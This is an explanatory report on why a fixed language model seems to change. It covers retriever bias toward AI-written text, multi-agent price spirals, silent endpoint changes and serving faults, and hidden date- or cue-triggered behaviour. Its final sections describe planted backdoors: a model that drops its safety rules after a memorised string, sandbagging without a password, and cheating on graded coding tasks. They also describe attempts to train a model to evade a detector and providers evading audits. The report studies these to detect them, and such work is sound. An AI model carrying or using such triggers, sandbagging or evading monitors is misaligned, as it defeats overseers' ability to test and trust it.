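Some search systems rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers, the models that match queries to documents, on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with AI-written versions. Each query's score is based on the top five results, with rank $i$ given weight $1/\log_2(1+i)$. The score is the human-written share of the total weight minus the AI-written share, so zero means no preference and a negative score favors AI-written passages. For example, if AI-written passages take ranks 1, 3 and 5, the score is −0.28.

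The five retrievers trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages all favoured AI-written text on all 14 datasets. Their scores ranged from −0.01 to −0.34, and 61 of the 70 results were statistically significant. The other eight retrievers showed no common preference. Among general-purpose retrievers, GTE favoured AI-written text on 13 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12.

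Huang and colleagues then trained three of the other retrievers on relevance examples. One of them, SimCSE, went from favouring human-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets to favouring AI-written text on 13. This is probably because passages marked as relevant tend to be easier for a language model to predict than other passages, and so do AI-written passages. A retriever can learn to treat predictable text as a sign of relevance. The link between predictability and ranking was weak, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.03, so other features of the text probably matter too.

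Because of this bias, an operator who replaces the retriever may raise or lower the share of AI-written text in a fixed language model's prompt. Huang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which search ranks AI-written pages higher and so encourages more of them. Their experiments measured only the ranking, so the claim that it encourages more AI-written pages is conjecture.

Language models themselves may have a similar preference. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), researchers asked models to choose between two texts, such as advertisements for the same product. The paper reports that the models favoured AI-written texts. Those texts may have been better, so the preference is not necessarily a bias. Comparing the models' choices with those of human readers can help separate bias from a difference in quality.

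### When the other party is also an AI

Agents already write much of what other agents read, at least in software. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes a search for traces of twelve coding agents in more than 180 million repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep projects. Adoption rose sharply in 2025. Searching only for bot accounts would have undercounted Claude Code thirtyfold, because many agents work through a person's account. A model that reads a message or a code change may therefore have no sign that another AI wrote it.

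Agents can also interact when nobody intended them to. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a test, according to an August report by the evaluation organisation METR.

AI systems that respond to each other can produce results that neither would produce alone. Suppose two shops let AI agents set the price of the same book. Shop A's agent charges 2% less than its rival, and shop B's charges 10% more because its customers value fast delivery. A tester who gives each agent a fixed rival price of $20 gets $19.60 and $22, both reasonable. Once the agents respond to each other, every round multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.10, or 1.078. After 30 rounds, the book costs more than nine times as much, even though both agents are still following the rules that gave reasonable prices in testing.

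### Why testing each model alone is not enough

Two fixed models in conversation are still two fixed mathematical functions. If model A has weights $\theta$ and model B has weights $\phi$, the probability of a whole conversation is

$$\prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)\; p_\phi(z_i \mid h_i, y_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the conversation before round $i$, $y_i$ is A's message and $z_i$ is B's reply. In principle, someone who knew how each model responds to every possible history could calculate how the pair behaves. In practice, testers try a small sample of histories. The histories that matter are the ones the two models create together, and a test of either model alone may contain none of them. The old results then have no overlap with the new use, so reweighting them can't help.

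Testing models separately also doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and an operator goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, it is wrong 10% of the time, even though each model's own score is 90% in both cases.

Visokay and colleagues' tests of AI-text detectors, which are AI models too, show that how much two models' errors overlap depends on the pair. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, missed 36% of the AI-written texts that Open Pangram, from the same company, had missed, but only 4% of those Open Pangram had caught. Open Pangram missed 28% of the texts overall, so both missed about 10%, nearly three times the share expected if their errors were independent. By contrast, Open Pangram and Binoculars, a detector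 of a different design, wrongly flagged 5,278 human-written pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected from independent errors. Finding this difference required running the detectors on the same texts.

These detectors did not see each other's answers. Agents that do could also copy each other's errors. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 often abandoned its own answer when a passage plausibly contradicted it. Another agent's wrong answer is also text in the prompt, so it might have a similar effect. But that experiment used prepared passages, and the rate among real agents could be quite different.

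The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of models. With $n$ models there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which makes 45 pairs for 10 models and 4,950 for 100. Counting every group of two or more, 10 models can form 1,013 groups. Copies of one model add further cases, since they can have different instructions, tools and memories, and a model may behave differently with a copy of itself than with a stranger.

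Test results for how a fixed model works with other models can also go out of date when those models change. If one of 20 models gets a new version, its pairings with the other 19 need new tests, even where the other model's weights haven't changed. If each model gets one new version a year, that means 380 pair tests a year for a single task.

Operators can reduce this burden by limiting how agents affect each other. A price ceiling would have stopped the two shops' spiral, whichever models the shops used. If agents can exchange only a few kinds of short, structured message, testers can cover many more of the possible histories. Free conversation allows far more histories than anyone can test. In that case, testing the whole group together gives better evidence than scoring each agent separately, although the results cover only the models and tasks tested.

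## When a chatbot seems to behave differently, did the model change or the world?

Changes in facts, users, software and other AI systems can make a fixed model seem different. Sometimes the provider has changed the model or the software that runs it. Either way, a user may find that a task that worked in March fails in June. People who use a hosted model can't inspect its weights, so they have to work out the cause from its outputs.

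### Seven possible causes

- New weights. The provider retrains the model or replaces it with another.
- A new system prompt or default setting. The weights stay the same, but the model receives different instructions or less time to reason. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.
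- A serving fault. The servers run the right weights incorrectly, or send requests to the wrong machine.
- Sampling noise. The probabilities are the same, but the software happens to pick a different answer.
- Different requests. Users now ask for harder or less familiar things.
- Changed facts. The model gives the same answer as before, and the answer is now wrong.
- Changed expectations. People who use a chatbot more notice more of its limits.

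Ordinary monitoring of an online service catches few of these changes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that an endpoint, the address to which programs send requests, can pass every check on speed and availability while its outputs change. New weights can cause this, but so can caching, routing, hardware or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money).

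### Aliases and snapshots

Programs specify a model by name. A name such as "gpt-4o" is usually an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. A name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to a snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises not to change. A program that uses an alias can therefore start using a model with new weights even though its own code hasn't changed.

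A snapshot fixes a model's weights, but the provider can still change the chips and software that run them. A name with a version number also doesn't always refer to a fixed snapshot. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company recorded the change in its public changelog, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also detected it from the outputs alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

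Snapshots also expire. In 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, according to the blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by Narayanan and Kapoor. A firm that wants to compare a model's current and past behaviour should therefore store the outputs as well as the prompts.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that firms treat a model update like a new version of a software library and block it until it passes their own tests. This works only if the old snapshot remains available while they test.

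### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The study compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

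OpenAI had openly labelled the snapshots as different versions, so the study couldn't reveal a silent update. It showed what could happen to a program when an alias moves from one version to the next.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, but its first version used only primes, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the answer they favored had changed. A model that always answers "composite" can't tell primes from composites, but it scores 0% on a test of primes and 50% on an even mix.

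Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from this balanced test. In their breakdown, the June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. (The paper gives the sum as 99.7%, an arithmetic error.) The June version was right about 99.8% of the composite numbers and 2.4% of the primes, so it would have scored 2.4% instead of 51.1% on a test of primes alone.

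The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the March version's 84% and the claim that it only guessed. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which about 95% of composite numbers have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded all composites with a factor that small. The March version could recognise that 16,450 is even and that 9,175 is divisible by 5, but it may have had no reliable way to recognise that a product of two large primes is composite.

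The June version had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. Losing the written reasoning could therefore account for about three-quarters of the drop in score.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests don't distinguish behaviour from capability. A model acquires most of its capabilities in pretraining, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, affects whether a given prompt brings out a capability. The study's programming test supports their argument. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code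 only. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed the tests was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version.

The June version was better on these 50 problems for someone who could adjust their prompts or remove the marks, but much worse for a firm whose software ran the model's output directly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, so the distinction between them matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

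### Three serving faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to faults in the infrastructure that served the models:

- Routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent more requests the wrong way, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.
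- Corrupted output. From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- Dropped tokens. New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

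About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault that misroutes a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because each user makes many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The errors were clustered because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some users got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, and on Amazon's cloud service it peaked at 0.18%.

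Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early fault would also have been hard to detect because it misrouted only 0.8% of requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average score would have dropped by no more than 0.8 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read to find examples.

### A changed product around the same models

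In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained again. This time the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Dates | What changed | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
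| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt told the model to keep its text very short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that none of these changes altered the weights. Deleting the reasoning and adding the instruction changed the model's input $x$, and the effort level was a setting, part of $s$. The software developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded but that the problems were in the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent.

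The system prompt is the most instructive of the three. Anthropic tested the new wording for several weeks and saw no decline. It ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had also released the prompt on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model that day got new weights and new instructions together. Comparing the product before and after the switch could not have separated their effects.

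Both accounts come from the company responsible for the faults, and outsiders can't check its logs. But they could have tested Anthropic's claim that its API, which gives programs direct access to the models, was unaffected in 2026. A user with stored outputs from February could have sent the same prompts again in April and compared the results.

### Finding the cause step by step

Suppose a firm tests its assistant in January and 90% of the answers are right. In June, customers say that it has got worse. The firm has kept its January prompts, including the system prompt and settings, along with several outputs for each. It can now run four checks, each of which changes one more thing:

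1. Replay the January prompts through the API on the same snapshot and grade the outputs by January's correct answers. Any date in the prompts should stay as it was, because a fixed model can respond differently to different dates. Apart from noise, only the weights or the serving software can have caused a drop.
2. Grade the same outputs by June's correct answers. A further drop means that facts have changed.
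3. Run a sample of June's requests on the same snapshot, with the January system prompt and settings. A further drop means that users now send requests the model handles less well.
4. Run June's requests through the product itself. A further drop points to the product's system prompt, settings or other software.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each cause would produce if it accounted for a ten-point drop by itself.

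| Cause | 1. Old prompts, old answers | 2. Old prompts, current answers | 3. New prompts, same snapshot | 4. New prompts, in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights or a serving fault | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Changed facts | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Different requests | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| New system prompt or default setting | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Sampling noise or changed expectations | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

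The first column from the left with an 80 identifies the cause. Several causes can act together. For example, scores of 90, 85, 85 and 80 would mean that changed facts lowered the score by five points and the product lowered it by another five.

Changing the system prompt at step 3 would mix the effects of two causes, so the firm has to keep the old one even if nobody uses it any more. The firm also needs the same graders throughout, since lower scores from a stricter grader in June would look like a decline at step 1.

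Scores can stay level while many answers change, so the firm should compare the outputs too. In the study of GPT-4, accuracy on a medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language models safely, suggests measuring

$$D = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,],$$

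where $g_t(x)$ is the type of action that version $t$ of a system takes on request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A rise in $D$ shows which requests to inspect. It would miss a wrong answer that replaced a right one, because both count as answering.

If the score drops at step 1, the firm has to work out whether the cause is new weights or a serving fault. A fault is often intermittent or limited to one platform, whereas new weights affect every request. If the model is open, the firm can run the prompts on its own copy of the weights, using software it controls. If that copy still reproduces January's pattern of answers and the provider's endpoint doesn't, either the weights or the software has changed at the provider, but the comparison can't show which.

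A replay can also miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, 250 replayed requests will include two affected ones on average, but none 13% of the time.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

All these comparisons need a measure of sampling noise. Chen and colleagues obtained one by running the same version twice. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain most of the change between March and June.

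A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose a model answered "Yes" to a prompt 70 times out of 100 in January and 55 times out of 100 in June. The test shuffles all 200 answers together, splits them into two groups of 100 and records the difference in "Yes" answers. After thousands of shuffles, about 4% show a gap of 15 or more, so a gap that large would be unusual if nothing had changed. With 14 out of 20 and 11 out of 20, the percentages are the same, but about half the shuffles show a gap at least as large.

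Repeating a test produces false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate, an hourly test would raise about 438 a year on an endpoint that never changed.

For longer replies, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole texts. They let $k$ count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and compute

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

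where $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the first sample and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the second. If both samples come from the same distribution, replies match as often across the samples as within them, and the result is zero on average. For one-word replies with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55 for "Yes", it is 0.58 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.52, or 0.045. A permutation test then shows whether such a value could be due to chance.

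With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, this test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. These differences included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. An audit cost less than a dollar.

*You've Changed* (2025) tests for a change by comparing the distributions of psycholinguistic features in two sets of outputs. Leshin and colleagues combine evidence from repeated samples to estimate when a change occurred.

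### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Some newer methods need only one token of output per request. Logprob tracking, developed by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the letter "x" and records the model's log probabilities for the most likely next tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly with server load, so the method averages them over several requests before comparing two periods. It requires an endpoint that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

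B3IT, the newer method from Chauvin and colleagues, works without them. It looks for border inputs, short prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most probable. If an update moves the two tokens' scores apart by a small amount $\delta$, the odds between them at temperature $T$ become

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\delta/T}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the odds at a temperature of 1 are 1.01 to 1, too close to even for anyone to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001 they are about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens about equally often now almost always produces the same one. The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

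The table compares the methods by AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) on deliberately small changes, including a single step of fine-tuning. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the endpoint must reveal | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Short answers | 0.878 | $332 |
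| Gao and colleagues' test | Longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

(The B3IT figures come from a separate experiment with more models and a slightly different set of changes, in which logprob tracking also did well.)

Gao and colleagues' test scored low because the changes were so small. In their own experiments, it nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except when both models were from the Llama family.

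### What audits of real endpoints have found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 had different output distributions from the weights Meta had released. Some differed more than they would have if the provider had substituted another model.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. They used a strict threshold to limit false alarms. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, although about six would be expected at the average rate over the time observed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

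B3IT flagged 8 of 53 endpoints as changed in 23 days, including the redirected Mistral model. The endpoints were mostly cheap ones, so this rate of change may not apply to the most widely used services.

A dishonest provider could try to evade such audits by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aims to make this harder for providers of open models. For each prompt, its test takes one reply from the provider and many from a trusted local copy, then ranks the provider's reply among them. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs few requests to the provider but must be able to run the model locally.

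All these tests check an endpoint, which is only part of the product most people use. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, a perfect monitor of Anthropic's API would have correctly shown no change while the product's users were getting worse answers.

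## Can a fixed model hold behaviour that appears only on certain dates or in certain situations?

A fixed model can hold such behaviour because its weights define a single rule for turning inputs into outputs, and that rule can treat inputs differently depending on what they contain. Researchers call this conditional behaviour, and they call the cue that sets it off a trigger. Much of it is harmless and intended, such as when a chatbot replies in Portuguese to a message in Portuguese or refuses a request for malware.

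A fixed rule can produce a change on a certain date. For example, a shop's price list might be a spreadsheet with a formula that takes 10% off from 1 January 2027. The prices would drop that day without anyone editing the formula. Someone who checked the list thousands of times in 2026 would have seen the full price every time.

A language model can work the same way. If $f$ and $g$ are two patterns of behaviour and $c$ is a cue, then

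$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} f(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ does not contain } c,\\ g(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } c. \end{cases}$$

A fixed model can follow a rule $f$ except when its input contains a cue $c$, such as a date or some sign of it. The only restriction is that the cue has to be in the input. If none of the test inputs contains $c$, this model gives the same results as a model that always follows $f$, so no analysis of those results can tell the two apart. Reading the weights doesn't tell them apart either, because a neural network has no line of code that states the condition.

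Li and Fung (2025) report in their survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, that people can deliberately plant behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The model can behave normally on other inputs and keep the planted behaviour through some kinds of safety training.

### What 100,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose a tester runs 100,000 prompts and the model never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

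$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 100,000 tests, the bound is 0.003%, or three failures per 100,000 prompts. This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same mix as the test prompts.

Now suppose that one prompt in a million contains a cue that always makes the model fail. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 test prompts contains it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

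The tester therefore has about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour. The bound is still correct, because the model's average failure rate on this mix is 0.0001%, a thirtieth of the bound. The tester would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including the cue at least once.

The harm might stay small if the cue stayed that rare in use. But the cue's frequency can change, and the average failure rate changes with it, as in the earlier example with two tasks.

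Most cues, such as topics or phrases, become more or less common gradually, but a date can become universal overnight. If an operator's software writes the current date into every system prompt, "2027" may appear in almost no prompts on 31 December 2026 and in all of them the next day. For a model that fails on 20% of prompts containing "2027" and on none without it, the average failure rate would jump from almost zero to 20%.

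Testers can do much better if they know which cue to look for. If they run 300 tests that all contain the cue and none fails, the same formula bounds the failure rate on such prompts at 1%. Single dates are easier to cover than most cues because there are few of them. Running 300 prompts for each day of the next five years would take about 548,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. But a trigger may combine a date with a topic or a kind of user, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

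### A detector that doesn't need to know the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to find conditional behaviour without knowing the trigger or what it sets off. Their method compares the suspect model's internal activations with those of a second model:

1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean, and run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.
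2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. Since the prompts almost certainly don't contain a rare trigger, the clean model copies the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure how far their activations still differ.

The better of the paper's two scores for most of the planted cases adds up the differences in direction over all layers $l$:

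$$s(x) = \sum_l \bigl(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x))\bigr),$$

where $h_l$ is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way, so identical activations give a score of zero. A high score means that the suspect processes a prompt in a way that ordinary prompts did not teach the other model to copy. It doesn't mean that the suspect's answer is harmful, and the method never looks at the answer.

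The table shows results for eight of the twelve models the researchers tested, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On a bell curve, about 5% of values lie above 1.6. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| Conditional behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain when a user gushes about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
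| Drops its safety rules after a memorised string | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Answers multiple-choice questions badly unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Repeats a hostile phrase after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution if the user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Treats topics sensitive in China differently (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
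| Treats topics sensitive in China differently (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Every planted trigger stood out clearly. The last two rows concern models that companies released, so they are the closest to behaviour found outside experiments, and their signal was much weaker. DeepSeek's signal would not have attracted attention on this score, although it was slightly above the 5% line on the other score. Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone installed the censorship deliberately, because their comparison can't distinguish deliberate censorship from other effects of post-training.

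An auditor wouldn't normally have prompts with the trigger, so the method depends on finding prompts close to it in meaning. The researchers prepared 518 groups of ten everyday prompts and ranked the groups by score. For the Harry Potter model, a group about Harry Potter and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise both scored in the top 5%, although neither was the trigger. An auditor who read those groups would have a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

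An arbitrary trigger, such as a memorised string of characters, doesn't resemble anything in a general set of prompts, so the method isn't expected to find it. In one model with such a trigger, the highest-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar crimes. This revealed tampering with the model's refusals but not the string that turned them off.

The ranking also puts 26 groups in its top 5% even when a model has no hidden behaviour, so a person has to judge whether those groups mean anything. The researchers deliberately placed a few groups near triggers, which makes the test easier than a real audit, and they used the same AI model to write the prompts and label their relevance.

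They also tried to train the Harry Potter model to evade detection, and concluded that it couldn't do so without sacrificing the planted behaviour. Their results are less reassuring than that conclusion. In one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, while the behaviour still appeared on 48% of the prompts that should trigger it. An auditor who read only the top 26 groups would have missed that group, and a harmful behaviour could still do damage at that rate.

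None of the twelve models responded to a date. The method might still work on date triggers, because nearby dates such as 3 and 4 March 2027 resemble each other, but the auditor would have to put a range of dates into the prompts. The auditor would also need access to the model's activations, which users of a hosted model don't have. All the tested models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models probably have. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

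### Do planted cases say anything about unplanted ones?

Planted cases show that a neural network can hold behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition, with no visible effect on what it does otherwise, and still do well on ordinary tests. This is true however the behaviour got into the weights, so an evaluator can't rule it out just because nobody tampered with the model.

Planting a triggered behaviour in a model does not show how often such behaviour arises by itself, even if the planting succeeds every time. In a planted case, someone chooses the trigger, prepares examples of it and trains the model until the behaviour is reliable. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to reward a model for behaving well until a particular day and badly afterwards. Planted triggers may also be easier to detect than natural ones, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, so a detector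 that works on planted triggers may miss natural ones.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose behaviour came to depend on conditions nobody had specified. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad training examples with plenty of good ones.

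A model fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful and harmless data can behave well on standard tests but misbehave when the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o misbehaved in under 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions, and GPT-4.1 in under 2.1%. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers to the same questions as Python strings, a mixture with only 20% insecure code was enough for GPT-4o to misbehave in 22.3% of its answers and GPT-4.1 in 31.2%.

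Asking for a Python string is harmless, and no training example paired that request with bad advice about medicine or money. The request only resembled the context of the insecure code examples. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after the insecure code, still left some misbehaviour when prompts had code-related cues.

This makes unplanned conditional behaviour much more plausible. Large training sets contain some bad examples among far more good ones, and any feature the bad examples share could become a cue. In principle, that feature could be a date, if many of the bad examples came from one period or had the same year in their prompts. But the researchers deliberately added large amounts of insecure code to the training data, and they describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They tested cues such as code and fish recipes, and their results don't show that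 a date would work the same way.

### Did GPT-4 write less in December?

The best-known claim that a model developed date-dependent behaviour by accident comes from late 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some guessed that it had learned from its training data that people work less in December. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional".

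Rob Lynch tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo by sending the same programming request many times, with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. He collected 477 replies for each month. The December replies were 4.9% shorter on average (4,086 against 4,298), and the reported p-value was below 0.0000003, which means that chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap (Willison, 2023).

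The small p-value makes the effect look larger than it was. With samples of this size, it implies that individual replies typically varied in length by about 630, three times the gap between the months. If the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a random December reply would have been longer than a random May reply about 40% of the time. No user could have noticed such a difference from a few conversations, so it would not explain the complaints even if it were real.

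CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result, and Semafor called the hypothesis "not proven". The experiment compared only two months on one task, so its result could reflect either a winter slump or the ordinary effect of changing a word in the prompt. To show a slump, Lynch would have needed to test all twelve months on several tasks and repeatedly get low results for December.

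### Larger tests of ordinary dates

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, ran a similar test but measured quality rather than length. They gave nine models the same questions, none of which depended on the date, with each date of 2024 in the system prompt. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on mathematics problems.

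Those figures compare the year's highest-scoring day with its lowest-scoring day, so two typical days would differ much less. The researchers found no seasonal pattern in the results. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02 across 27 combinations of models and datasets. When they compared pairs of models on the same date, both were on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. For one model, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy as much as changing the date did.

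The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure about. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed. The date seems to change the answer when the top options are almost equally likely, much as rounding does. GPT-5.1, whose provider adds the date itself, also varied by up to 4 percentage points, or about eight answers, on a 198-question test over a single week in December 2025.

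These results count against a general December effect, but they don't rule one out for GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't tested. Some models do respond more to certain months. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that January dates changed the outputs of Llama 3.2 3B five times as much as its median date did. For two other models, the year mattered more than the month.

Zahran and colleagues tested six open models on four benchmarks, with all randomness removed. Changing the date to another within 2024–2026 moved a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The gains and losses mostly cancelled, so the total score changed by only about two points. No date in that period caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy compared with the baseline date, although with 96 questions per benchmark the researchers could have missed a small loss.

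They then used an optimisation method to search for the dates, from any year, that changed the outputs most. Some of these dates greatly lowered the scores of the two Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on MMLU questions with a date in the year 3846, and 28.1 points lower on mathematics problems with one in 1342. At least in the smaller Llama model, many of the lost points came from refusals, and replies often cast doubt on the date itself. The other four models' scores did not fall significantly.

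This is real conditional behaviour that nobody is known to have planted, and ordinary sampling would have missed it. The damage depended on the day and month as well as the year. When the researchers kept the day at 14 July and varied the year from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on either test. But nobody will ever use the model on the dates that triggered the failure, and the failure was obvious.

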